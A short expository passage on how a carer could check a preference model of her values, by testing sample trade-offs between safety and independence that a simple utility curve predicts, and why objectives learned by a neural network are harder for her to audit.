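Few people could tell whether an exponent of 0.5 describes their values, so the observer would have to translate the curve into sample trades. For example, the observer could ask whether the carer would give up 3 points of safety for 5 of independence when her patient has 4 of safety and 9 of independence. The curve predicts that she would refuse, so if she accepts, the curve is wrong at that point. If a neural network replaced the formula, she could check only the trades someone thought to show her.

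When the method leaves two arrangements unranked, the carer can easily dispute this by looking at them and saying that she prefers one. She would find it harder to check the objectives that the method has learned from her answers, particularly if there are three or more, because they may be mixtures that match none of the values she would name.
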